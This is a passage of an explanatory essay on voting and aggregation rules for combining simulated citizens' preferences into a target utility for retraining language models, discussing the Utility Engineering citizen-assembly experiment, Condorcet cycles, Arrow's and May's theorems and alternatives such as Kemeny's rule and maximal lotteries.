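# Aggregation rules for turning simulated citizens' preferences into a single target utility for language models

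## How a panel of simulated citizens becomes a training target

Utility control is the retraining of a language model so that its preferences over states of the world match a chosen target. The target could come from a single person, but some researchers take it from a panel of simulated citizens. Each simulated citizen, or persona, is a language model that answers as a person with a particular profile might, such as a widowed sixty-year-old nurse in Ohio or a young electrician in Texas. Personas disagree, so the researchers need an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines the panel's preferences into one collective result. Majority vote is one such rule. Another averages numbers that represent how much each persona values each option. The two rules can produce different results from the same panel, and models trained on those results will then acquire different preferences.

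The problem became practical in February 2025, when Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), most of them at the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, retrained a small language model on the votes of such a panel in *Utility Engineering*. They argued more broadly that language models already have fairly consistent preferences and that some of these are objectionable. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and most of the models they examined clustered on the left of American politics. They proposed replacing these preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery to deliberate on a contested issue, and simulated the assembly with another language model.

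### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues use "outcome" to mean a short description of a state of the world, such as the gift of a kayak, a national carbon tax or an asteroid strike. To measure a model's preferences, they show it two outcomes, labelled A and B, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and accept only a letter as the answer. They ask each question twenty times, ten times in each order, and record how often the model chooses each outcome. They use both orders because a model with no clear preference often gives the same letter regardless of which outcome it labels. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose by content when the sum was $10,000 or $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a fifty-fifty split, which is a reasonable way to record indifference.

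A utility assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For a finite list of outcomes, such numbers exist whenever the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. One can then order the outcomes from worst to best and number them in that order.

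Numbers of this sort carry only ordinal information, meaning the order of the outcomes. The utilities 1, 2 and 3 therefore describe the same preferences as 1, 2 and 300. Cardinal information also includes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. As with temperature, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but changing them does not affect whether one gap is twice another. Economists traditionally get cardinal information from choices between gambles. If somebody is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss that yields either A or C, then B lies halfway between A and C on that person's scale. A single choice between two certain outcomes shows only which one the person prefers, not by how much.

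Repeated choices do contain something more than an order, because a chooser who wavers between two outcomes leaves a different record from one who never wavers. The Bradley–Terry model makes use of this. It gives each outcome a utility u and sets the chance of choosing A over B by the difference between the two:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

A utility difference of 0 gives a chance of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Suppose a chooser takes A over B in 73% of trials and B over C in 73% of trials. The model then puts A one unit above B and B one unit above C, so it predicts that the chooser will take A over C in 88% of trials. This prediction can be tested by having the chooser pick between A and C.

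The Thurstonian model, which Mazeika and colleagues use, rests on the same idea with a different picture of the noise. Each outcome's utility is a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher draw:

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, A wins only 59% of the time. An outcome with a high average utility can still lose often if the chooser's valuation of it varies widely.

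Neither model fixes a zero point, so adding five to every utility changes no predictions. In the Thurstonian model, doubling every mean and standard deviation also leaves the predictions unchanged. The noise sets the unit, so a large gap between two utilities means that the chooser picks one outcome over the other very consistently. Whether it also means that the chooser wants that outcome much more is disputed.

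To fit the model, Mazeika and colleagues searched for the means and standard deviations whose predicted percentages were closest to the observed ones. Their main measurements used 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs, and they asked about 8,965 of those pairs. They began with random pairs, fitted the model, and then favoured pairs whose fitted utilities were close together and whose outcomes had so far appeared in few comparisons. In the version of the paper for the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, they reported that GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of choices on pairs not used in the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a chooser that answers at random. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

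That is good evidence that one utility can summarise much of what a large model chooses, but it doesn't explain the remaining inconsistencies. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the assumption that these are just noise around a single ranking. Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models are usually taken to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates.

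The property holds when the noise is the same for every outcome. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes, and the potential victims of a runaway car, and found violations too large for such noise to explain. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

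A mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, each with its own ranking, often predicted the choices better. On the runaway-car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B behaved as though it had one ranking and Qwen 3.6 35B as though it had nearly three. The finding only partly applies to *Utility Engineering*, because a single Thurstonian model with unequal standard deviations can violate strong stochastic transitivity. But such a model cannot produce a cycle like the one about the athlete, because its means always form a single order. A single respondent may therefore already behave as though it has several rankings, before anyone assembles a panel.

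### The citizen-assembly experiment

Mazeika and colleagues began with 373 outcomes, which form 69,378 pairs. They drew 12,746 questions from these pairs, and each question was a choice between two outcomes. They kept 10,196 questions for training and 2,550 for testing.

For each question, the researchers drew six profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Each profile lists age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. The researchers added a party to each, choosing Democrat or Republican with equal probability. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, played all six personas. The researchers instructed it to take account of the biases and beliefs that fit each profile and to speak with a matching accent. They also told Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans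 not to assume moderate ones. This moves the Democrats toward the centre and the Republicans away from it, so some of the panel's opinion comes from the prompt rather than the census data.

It is doubtful that a model can infer much about a person's values from a census profile. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) call sociodemographic traits "only indirect proxies" for the values behind people's answers, and build personas from survey responses about cultural values instead. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, goes further and models particular people. He used data from an online experiment in Brazil to examine whether a "digital twin" of a participant can predict their views on policy proposals they have not yet evaluated. The twin's predictions can be checked against the real person's answers, which is not possible for a persona made from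 a census row and a random party.

Each persona in the 2025 experiment cast one vote on its question. The six did not confer. Mazeika and colleagues appeal to deliberative democracy to justify the assembly as a source of values, and their diagram of the method has the citizens reach consensus, but the procedure contains no discussion in which anybody could change their mind. It is closer to an opinion poll. The result for each question is the vote share, the fraction of the panel that prefers the first outcome to the second:

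p = (votes for the first outcome) / 6

With six voters, p can take only seven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth, and it only roughly estimates the value a larger panel would have given.

The vote shares then served as labels for the training of a second and much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This model saw the question without any persona and gave a probability to each of the two possible answers. The training penalised it by the cross-entropy loss, in which P₁ and P₂ are the model's probabilities for the first and the second outcome:

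Loss = −p · log P₁ − (1 − p) · log P₂

If the two probabilities sum to one, the loss is lowest when P₁ equals p. Suppose that four of the six personas prefer the first outcome. A model that gives this outcome a probability of two thirds has a loss of 0.64, the minimum for that question. A model that gives it 99% has a loss of 1.54, because it gives only 1% to the answer that a third of the panel preferred. Training therefore moves the model toward the panel's actual split and away from overconfidence in the majority's answer. Machine-learning researchers call a fractional label like this a soft label, and a label that marks one answer as correct a hard label.

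A second term in the loss protected the model's other abilities by penalising any change from the original model's activations, layer by layer, on a general collection of instructions. The researchers also froze the final layer, which turns activations into words. They went through the training questions twice.

Before training, the small model agreed with the majority of the simulated panel on 73.2% of the test questions. After training, it agreed on 90.6%. Disagreements fell by about two thirds, which is a substantial effect for such a simple method. The starting figure shows that the small model already shared many of the preferences of the panel, which was simulated by a model from the same family.

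The test questions may not all have been new to the model. The figure of 12,746 is exactly twice the number of pairs that the researchers' default sampling formula gives for 373 outcomes, which would fit if each pair appeared once in each order. Mazeika and colleagues do not say that they used both orders. If they did, and then split the questions at random, most test questions also appeared in the training set with the options reversed, and 90.6% overstates how well the training carries over to unfamiliar pairs.

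Two further measurements bear on whether the retraining changed more than the model's questionnaire answers. For one, on politics, the researchers fitted utilities over 150 American policy proposals for a range of models and for politicians impersonated by Llama-3.3-70B, then plotted them all on a map whose axes capture the main differences among them. The retrained model stood apart from the cluster of other models, and the researchers describe its political bias as visibly reduced. They do not quantify the reduction, and the same 70B model simulated both the citizen panel and the politicians. In *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, an AI Safety Newsletter summary for general readers, the Center for AI Safety wrote of improved alignment with "broadly accepted social values". The experiment cannot support that claim because no humans voted in it. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika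 and colleagues more cautiously call the work a proof of concept that uses language models as stand-ins for people.

The other measurement tested whether the model acts on its utilities. Mazeika and colleagues asked the model open questions, such as which painting from a museum it would save from a fire, and counted how often it chose the option with the highest fitted utility. It did so 36.6% of the time before retraining and 30.0% after. They regard the tendency as mostly preserved, although the rate was already low and fell by nearly a fifth.

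Later evidence gives more reason for caution about inferring a model's conduct from its choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models carried out tasks with either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome at stake, according to their own rankings, and blind judges compared the results. Work done for the high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Effort is only one kind of behaviour, and these models had not gone through utility control. Still, a model may learn to choose as a panel would without any change in how well it works for the outcomes it picks.

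### Where aggregation enters

*Utility Engineering* aggregates the simulated citizens' preferences by two different rules, though it has no section on aggregation. In training, the target is the vote share, so when the citizens split four to two, the ideal student reproduces that split. Testing counts the same split as a win for the option with four votes, because the target there is the majority's choice.

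The two rules match only on which side of 50% the model's probability should fall. A model would score 100% on the test whether it gave every majority choice a probability of 51% or 99%, though either way it would have learned the vote shares badly. The rise to 90.6% therefore shows that the model learned which outcome usually wins, but not whether it learned how divided the panel was, which it was trained to predict. Six voters can also split three to three, leaving no majority, and Mazeika and colleagues do not explain how they labelled these ties.

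The first step discards the voters' identities. A cross-entropy loss with a label of four sixths equals the average of six losses, four with the first outcome as the correct answer and two with the second. Showing the small model the six votes one at a time, without names, would therefore give it the same training objective on average. In this respect the training resembles a pooled fit, which fits one utility to all the personas' choices together.

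The panel supplies only votes, and the procedure never averages utilities. A persona that barely prefers a carbon tax to a kayak counts the same as one that has campaigned for the tax all its life. The paper describes rewriting the model's utilities to match those of the assembly, which could wrongly suggest that the procedure combines six utilities into a seventh. The researchers estimate utilities afterwards, by fitting a Thurstonian model to the retrained model's own choices.

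The data are also too sparse to give each persona its own utility. Each question has its own six profiles, so apart from chance repeats, each persona behind the 76,476 votes answers only one question. That vote ranks two outcomes and leaves the other 371 unranked. A likely reason for the design is the number of answers that individual utilities would require. With the researchers' default settings, fitting one utility over 373 outcomes takes 6,373 pairs with twenty answers each, or about 127,000 answers. Fitting one for every member of a standing panel of 100 personas would take nearly 13 million.

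Because the personas' utilities are missing, the experiment can provide evidence about only some aggregation rules. Majority vote and vote shares need only the votes. Researchers couldn't use these data to apply a rule that adds or averages the personas' utilities, even as a check on the other two.

### Later work with the same method

Later work building on the paper has used its method of measuring preferences more than its retraining. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the same elicitation and Thurstonian fit to 144 scenarios about education, but does not try to replace the preferences it measures. The list is short enough that the study covers all 10,296 pairs, with ten queries each, instead of sampling them.

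*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what the assembly experiment left out, because it measures utilities separately for each persona. The researchers had a model choose which of two tasks to carry out, using a pool of 6,000 tasks, and repeated the measurement under different personas. The personas were characters, not citizens. The utilities of an "evil" persona correlated slightly negatively with those of the model's default assistant persona (r = −0.15), so a change of prompt can change the fitted utility a great deal.

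Gilg and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, to predict the assistant's utilities. The same probe predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, and in every pairing they tried, it predicted better than the plain similarity between the two personas' utilities. The personas evidently share some of the model's internal representation of preferences. When one model plays every member of a panel, this is a reason to doubt that the members are as independent as a hundred separate people, though the study did not test census personas.

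### A panel of one hundred personas

With separate utilities for every persona, we can compare all the aggregation rules on the same panel. In a small invented example, 100 personas face three outcomes, A, B and C, and an observer knows the exact utility each persona gives to each outcome. The personas fall into three groups.

| Group | Number of personas | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
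|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 52 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 33 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Each persona votes for whichever of two outcomes it values more. A member of Group 3 votes for B over C, and would do the same if its utility for B were 2 instead of 10. The 10 may mean that these fifteen personas care about B far more than any other persona cares about any outcome, or only that they use larger numbers. Different aggregation rules select different outcomes from this panel as the model's target.

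## The case for majority vote, and the problem of cycles

The panel of one hundred selects A by majority vote. The 52 members of Group 1 prefer A to both B and C, so A beats each by 52 votes to 48. B beats C by 67 to 33, because Group 3 sides with Group 1 on that pair. The three majorities give the order A, B, C, and any utility that preserves this order, such as 3, 2 and 1, can serve as the target. The other 48 personas all rank A last, and no one on the panel ranks B last.

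A defender of majority vote can still think A is the right answer for those 48 personas. Each persona has one equally weighted vote on each pair. The rule uses only the direction of each preference, so the researchers don't have to decide what Group 3's 10 for B means. The rule is also easy to check, since anyone who has the votes can recount them. This is less common in machine learning than one might expect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that the loss functions used to train models on many people's preferences act as voting rules, often without the designers having chosen one.

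The mathematician Kenneth May gave the argument a precise form in 1952. Suppose that a group must decide between two options, x and y, and that each member prefers x, prefers y or is indifferent. May proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions:

1. The rule returns a result for every possible set of votes: a win for x, a win for y or a tie.
2. The result stays the same if two members exchange votes (anonymity).
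3. If every member's preference reverses, the result reverses too (neutrality).
4. If x is winning or tied, and one member then moves toward x while nobody else changes, x wins outright (positive responsiveness).

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the numbers on each side matter. Neutrality implies that equal numbers give a tie, because reversing everybody's preference leaves the numbers unchanged. Positive responsiveness ensures that one extra vote breaks the tie and that further votes for the same side cannot undo the win.

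The conditions exclude several familiar rules. Requiring two thirds for any change favours the status quo, which breaks neutrality. If a vote short of two thirds counts as a tie instead, one more vote will usually leave the tie in place, which breaks positive responsiveness. Giving some members extra votes breaks anonymity. But the theorem covers only rules based on votes alone, so it cannot show that a rule using strengths of preference would be worse. It also covers only two options, whereas a target utility has to rank hundreds. The obvious extension is to hold a separate majority vote on every pair, but the results can form a cycle.

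### How majorities form a cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem of cycles in 1785. Suppose one persona ranks three outcomes A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A utility can represent each persona's ranking, but none can represent the majority's preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), which together imply u(A) > u(A).

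Majority cycles can occur in real elections. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) use the ranked ballots to reconstruct the 2022 race for a school board seat in Oakland, California. Head to head, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Whoever takes the seat, a majority would have preferred one of the others. Song (2021) notes in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* that when a group with cyclic preferences votes on one pair at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome. With persona panels, researchers usually ask about only some of the pairs. If they ask about A against B and B against C, a model trained on the answers may predict that the panel prefers A to C even when two thirds of it prefer C.

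In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no other way of combining rankings fully escapes this difficulty. The standard form of his theorem concerns rules that take each voter's ranking of three or more options and always return a complete and transitive collective ranking, whatever the voters' rankings are. Arrow also required that the collective ranking put x above y if every voter prefers x to y, and that the collective order of x and y depend only on how the voters order those two. The second requirement is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. With a finite number of voters, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, which copy the strict preferences of one fixed voter.

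Pairwise majority vote satisfies both of the added requirements and has no dictator, but it cannot guarantee transitivity. The theorem shows that every non-dictatorial rule must fail one of the demands for some set of rankings, but it does not show that cycles are common. It also does not apply to rules that add up utilities on a common scale, because it assumes that voters supply only rankings.

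A reward model gives each possible response of a language model a score, and training then pushes the language model toward responses with high scores. The score therefore has the same role as a target utility. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score, by any amount. They prove that, leaving ties aside, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, one response beats all the others in majority votes, another beats all that remain, and so on, so the scores can follow that order. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so a search for cycles need only examine triples.

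### How often cycles occur

Liu and colleagues went on to ask how likely a cycle is if people rank responses at random. With at least three people and every ranking equally likely, the chance of at least one cycle among n responses is at least

1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂ · n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance approaches certainty as the number of responses grows, and three people are enough. Adding people does not have this effect: with three options and equally likely rankings, the chance of a cycle settles at 8.77% as the electorate grows, according to the earlier work that Song summarises.

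It is extreme to assume that all rankings are equally likely, so Liu and colleagues extended the result to the Luce model, which gives each response a weight. A person picks a first choice with probabilities proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The bound still holds if all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, though the constants now depend on those numbers and on the number of people. Every response must still have a fair chance of beating every other, which is not true of a list that contains both a kayak and an asteroid strike.

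Evidence from elections, however, suggests that cycles are rare. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which voters had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. They converted the ratings to rankings and compared every pair. A cycle left only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, without a winner, and none of the 212 parliamentary elections. The Peruvian cycle disappeared once they weighted respondents to correct for underrepresented groups. Todd and Volić, using actual ranked ballots, found a Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other head-to-head, in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones and all 328 Australian ones.

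These figures are reassuring about elections, which need only a winner. A target utility needs a full order, so a cycle in the middle of the list is as damaging as one at the top. Barbaro and Kurella found cycles below a winner in four elections. Song's count is closer to what a target requires, because he examined every triple of politicians in 1,022 German surveys. He found cycles, counting those that involve a tie, in 206 of 181,579 triples, or 0.113%. The 373 outcomes of the citizen-assembly experiment form about 8.6 million triples, of which roughly 9,700 would be cyclic at Song's rate. This number is only an illustration, because preferences about politicians are a poor guide to preferences about kayaks or carbon taxes. But it shows how cycles can be rare in any one triple, as in the surveys, and still be almost certain to appear somewhere in a long list, as the theory predicts.

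Cycles are also more common outside politics. Only 73.62% of the 22,309 internet polls that Todd and Volić examined had a Condorcet winner. The polls with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, so they resemble a persona panel more than a national election does. Some of the other polls may have lacked a winner because of ties rather than cycles, since ties are common when few people vote. Similarly, in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), only 37% of the rankings of cities had an option that beat all others, but another 28% had one that lost to none and tied with at least one. Large electorates can have cycles too. Kurrild-Klitgaard's *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (2001) found one in a poll about whom Danes wanted as prime minister.

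The usual explanation for why cycles are rare in politics is that voters' preferences share a structure. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line, say from left to right, so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority vote produces no cycles when preferences are single-peaked. With three options, preferences are single-peaked exactly when there is some option nobody ranks last. In Condorcet's example, each option is somebody's last choice, so no ordering makes the preferences single-peaked. In the panel of one hundred, nobody ranks B last, so preferences are single-peaked along the line A, B, C and a cycle is impossible. Barbaro and Kurella think preferences over parties depend on a few lines of conflict, or even one, and that this is enough to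 prevent most cycles even where preferences are not perfectly single-peaked.

It is harder to see how national carbon taxes, pets, scientific discoveries and disasters could be ordered along a single line. But nearly everyone will agree on many of those comparisons, and if each persona has a consistent ranking, unanimity on even one pair among three outcomes rules out a cycle among them. Cycles are most likely among outcomes that divide the panel about evenly and for unrelated reasons.

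Nobody appears to have published a count of Condorcet cycles in a persona panel. The closest data come from Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. For each of six political topics, they had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini play 100 personas, each of whom ranked 100 statements. Cycles would be easy to count from these complete rankings, but the researchers used them to compare the winners under different voting rules. A low count would be weak evidence that cycles are rare among people, because one model played every persona.

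Small panels can also produce misleading majorities without any cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues distinguish the two problems in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*. They rarely found cycles in samples drawn from election surveys in Germany, France and the United States, but a sample's majority can still differ from the population's. If a population favours A over B by 52% to 48%, a random panel of six has a majority for A only 38% of the time, ties 31% of the time and has a majority for B the remaining 31%.

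The citizen-assembly experiment also made chance cycles more likely, because new personas answered each question. If the population splits evenly on all three pairs of a triple and a separate panel votes on each pair, then, ignoring ties, the eight possible combinations of majorities are equally likely. Two of the eight are cycles, so a quarter of such triples would be cyclic by chance, even if every persona had a consistent ranking. Having the same panel vote on every pair removes this source of cycles.

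### What training does with a cycle

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, examine what happens when researchers fit a single utility to a cycle. Suppose two thirds of a panel prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote share of two thirds requires a utility difference of log 2, or about 0.69. The three required differences add up to 3 log 2, but the actual differences around the cycle add up to zero for any utility, because each outcome's utility is added once and subtracted once.

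The best compromise is to give all three outcomes the same utility. The fitted model then predicts an even split on every pair, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.637 for a model free to predict two thirds each time. More data cannot close that gap. If the researchers replace the vote shares with hard majority labels, equal utilities are still best, but the gap rises from 0.057 to 0.693 because the labels treat all three majority preferences in the cycle as certain.

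A larger model does not necessarily help. Reward models convert each response into a list of features and compute a score from them, so responses with identical features get identical scores. Dong and colleagues prove that the avoidable loss has exactly two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The other is how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any single score, and it tends to grow, because richer features reveal conflicts that coarser ones average out. They observed both trends in ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, and the total loss was often lowest with a medium number of features.

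A target of vote shares can fail in this way even without a Condorcet cycle. In the panel of one hundred, A beats B with 52% and B beats C with 67%. A Bradley–Terry utility that fits those two shares predicts that A beats C with 69%, but the true share is 52%. A majority target needs only the order A, B, C, which a utility can represent exactly. Majority vote has this advantage whenever the majorities contain no cycle.

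Dong and colleagues' result applies to anything that scores outcomes one at a time. The small language model in the citizen-assembly experiment read both outcomes together and gave a probability for the pair, so it could in principle learn the two-thirds majority on each of the three pairs. Its preferences would then match the panel's, but no utility could represent them. A Thurstonian model fitted to them afterwards would rate A, B and C about equally, even though the language model had a clear preference on every pair. Researchers who want the retrained model to have coherent preferences therefore have to break the cycles before training, or accept that the fitting will remove them.

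### Ways to break a cycle

Voting theorists have proposed many rules that follow the majority when it forms an order and do something else when it does not. The simplest is Copeland's rule, which scores each outcome by its pairwise wins minus its losses. It is quick to compute and needs only the winner of each pair, but it ignores the size of the majorities, so a win by 52 to 48 counts as much as a unanimous one. It also cannot pick a winner from a simple cycle. In Oakland, each of the three candidates had one win and one loss, so all three tie.

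Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual votes, counting every voter and every pair. In Oakland this is Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo, which overrides only the 46-vote majority for Manigo over Hutchinson. Because the result is a full ranking, it could serve as a target utility. However, the number of possible rankings grows very quickly with the length of the list, and no known method finds the best one efficiently in every case, so researchers might have to settle for an approximation for 373 outcomes. Kemeny's rule also violates Arrow's independence condition. Manigo would have beaten Hutchinson if Resnick had not stood, but ranks below Hutchinson with Resnick on the list. A persona panel's ranking of two outcomes could likewise depend on which others the researchers included.

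Different rules for resolving cycles can choose different winners. Todd and Volić compared four rules on 16 elections without a Condorcet winner. Three established rules (minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's) agreed when ties did not interfere, while the authors' own rule, which uses more of the information in the margins, matched them only six times. The agreement deserves some caution, because the paper lists one candidate as the winner of a Minneapolis election under all three established rules, but its margins favour another. The authors may have measured the size of a defeat differently.

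A maximal lottery assigns each outcome a probability instead of choosing a single winner. The probabilities are set so that a random draw does at least as well on average as any rival, measured by the margin of votes. In Condorcet's three-persona example, each outcome has a probability of one third. With the Oakland margins, Hutchinson gets 62%, Manigo 33% and Resnick 5%. Manigo does well despite her heavy loss to Resnick because she is the only candidate who beats Hutchinson, the favourite. The method treats a symmetrical cycle fairly, but it returns probabilities instead of a ranking, and many people will object to settling questions of value by chance.

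Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to language models. The developers first train a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer. They then set up a game in which two language models compete to produce the response that people prefer, and look for a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. No step requires a single score for each response, so cycles are not a problem. However, the training procedure is more complicated, and it yields a way of choosing responses rather than a utility over outcomes. The method's guarantees about people's welfare depend on how strongly they hold their preferences.

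Liu and colleagues overstate a further benefit of Nash learning when they conclude that it tends to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, without ties, the trained model settles on a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise mixes at least three. Their conclusion relies on a random-ranking model in which a Condorcet winner becomes improbable as the number of responses grows. Minorities benefit only when there is no Condorcet winner, which depends little on the minority's size. In one of the paper's own examples, a response beats its three rivals with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, and the model produces it every time. For the panel of one hundred, both Nash learning and a maximal lottery would likewise choose A every time, even though 48 members rank it last.

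### Cycles within a single persona

All of these rules assume that each voter has a consistent ranking. Chawla and colleagues' work on mixtures of rankings within one model casts doubt on this assumption for personas. They explain a model's inconsistent choices by the same mechanism that produces Condorcet's cycles. The model draws on several rankings, and although none of these contains a cycle, its combined answers do. The inconsistencies remained when they held the prompt wording and option order fixed.

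They also estimated how many rankings each model behaves as though it has, giving more weight to the rankings it uses more. On dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, DeepSeek-R1 14B had an effective number of 4.9, compared with 2.6 for a set of human answers. OLMo 3 7B also scored 4.9 when comparing the populations of American cities, where only one ranking is correct, so some of the extra rankings probably reflect gaps in knowledge rather than competing values. The figures near five are the least certain, because in tests on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

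A cycle in a panel's votes can therefore mean that consistent personas disagree, or that individual personas contradict themselves. Researchers can use Copeland's or Kemeny's rule to decide whose preference gives way when personas disagree, but inconsistent personas call for better measurement, such as repeated questions, a clearer profile or a different model. Researchers can tell the two problems apart by asking each persona about the same pairs several times and checking its answers for cycles before combining them with those of other personas. The citizen-assembly data do not allow this check, because each persona voted only once.

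### The tyranny of the majority

The oldest objection to majority rule, which applies even without cycles, is that a majority can get everything it wants. In the panel of one hundred, the majority's ranking is A, B, C, the same as that of Group 1, which has 52 personas. The other 48 personas have no effect on the target, and they never will if Group 1 votes as a bloc on every question.

Chooi and colleagues propose testing results of this kind with the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin in 1981. A group may block an option if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it, and smaller groups need a larger share. A group with 30% of the voters needs more than 70% of the alternatives. Suppose a language model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority likes the insult best. Majority rule selects the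 insult, but any group with more than 1% of the voters can block it if its members all prefer every neutral statement.

In the panel of one hundred, the 48 opponents of A prefer two of the three outcomes, or 67%, to it. They need more than 52% to block A, so they can block it. Group 1 can block C for the same reason, which leaves only B. The test finds a compromise that majority vote does not choose, without measuring how strongly anyone prefers one outcome to another. However, it only identifies acceptable options and does not rank a list of hundreds.

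Defenders of majority vote can cite May's theorem, which implies that in a choice between A and B, any rule that lets 48 personas defeat 52 must count some votes for more than others or favour one option in advance. They can also reply that majorities shift. A persona in the minority on taxes may be in the majority on animal welfare, and over hundreds of varied outcomes few will lose every time. Barbaro and Kurella mention that some political theorists even welcome cycles, because no majority is secure while another can form against it. This reply suits parliaments better than utility control, because a defeated party can try again at the next election, while a model's training fixes the result until somebody repeats the process.

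Tests with personas suggest that majority rules seldom do as badly as they do in the invented panel. Chooi and colleagues measure how badly an option fails the veto test by the fraction of voters one would have to disregard before no group could block it. That fraction is about 15% for A in the panel of one hundred. They applied several voting rules to 20 personas' rankings of 20 statements, then checked the winners against all 100 personas and all 100 statements. Schulze's rule, which always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, averaged between 0.3% and 1.1% depending on the topic. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, averaged 8.7% on abortion, worse than a statement picked at random. However, a set of 20 statements usually includes a broadly acceptable one, while a choice between a carbon tax and no carbon tax offers no middle ground.

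No version of majority vote takes into account whether the losing side cares more. A defender will answer that nobody has shown that Group 3's utility of 10 reflects a stronger wish than another persona's utility of 1, and that a rule using these numbers would reward personas that exaggerate. That answer holds only as long as there is no sound way to compare utilities across personas.

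## The case for mean utility, and what Harsanyi's theorem proves

If researchers can compare utilities across personas, the simplest way to count strength of preference is to average them. In the panel of one hundred, A has a mean utility of 0.52, B of 1.925 and C of 0.48, so the target ranks B first, A second and C last. The fifteen personas in Group 3 decide this result. They contribute 150 of the 192.5 points in B's total, and without them A would lead with a mean of 0.61 against 0.5 for B. B would still win if they valued it at 2 instead of 10, because only 52 personas prefer A to B and each of them loses only half a point when B is chosen over A.

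Advocates of the mean think a rule should respond to such differences. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example about five kindergarten children. Under one option, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Majority vote picks the first option by four to one. Mean utility picks the second, provided that the fifth child's recovery adds more utility than the four extra toys combined.

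This shows that adding utilities can give a sensible answer, but not why anyone should add them rather than combine them another way. The economist John Harsanyi offered a reason in 1955.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

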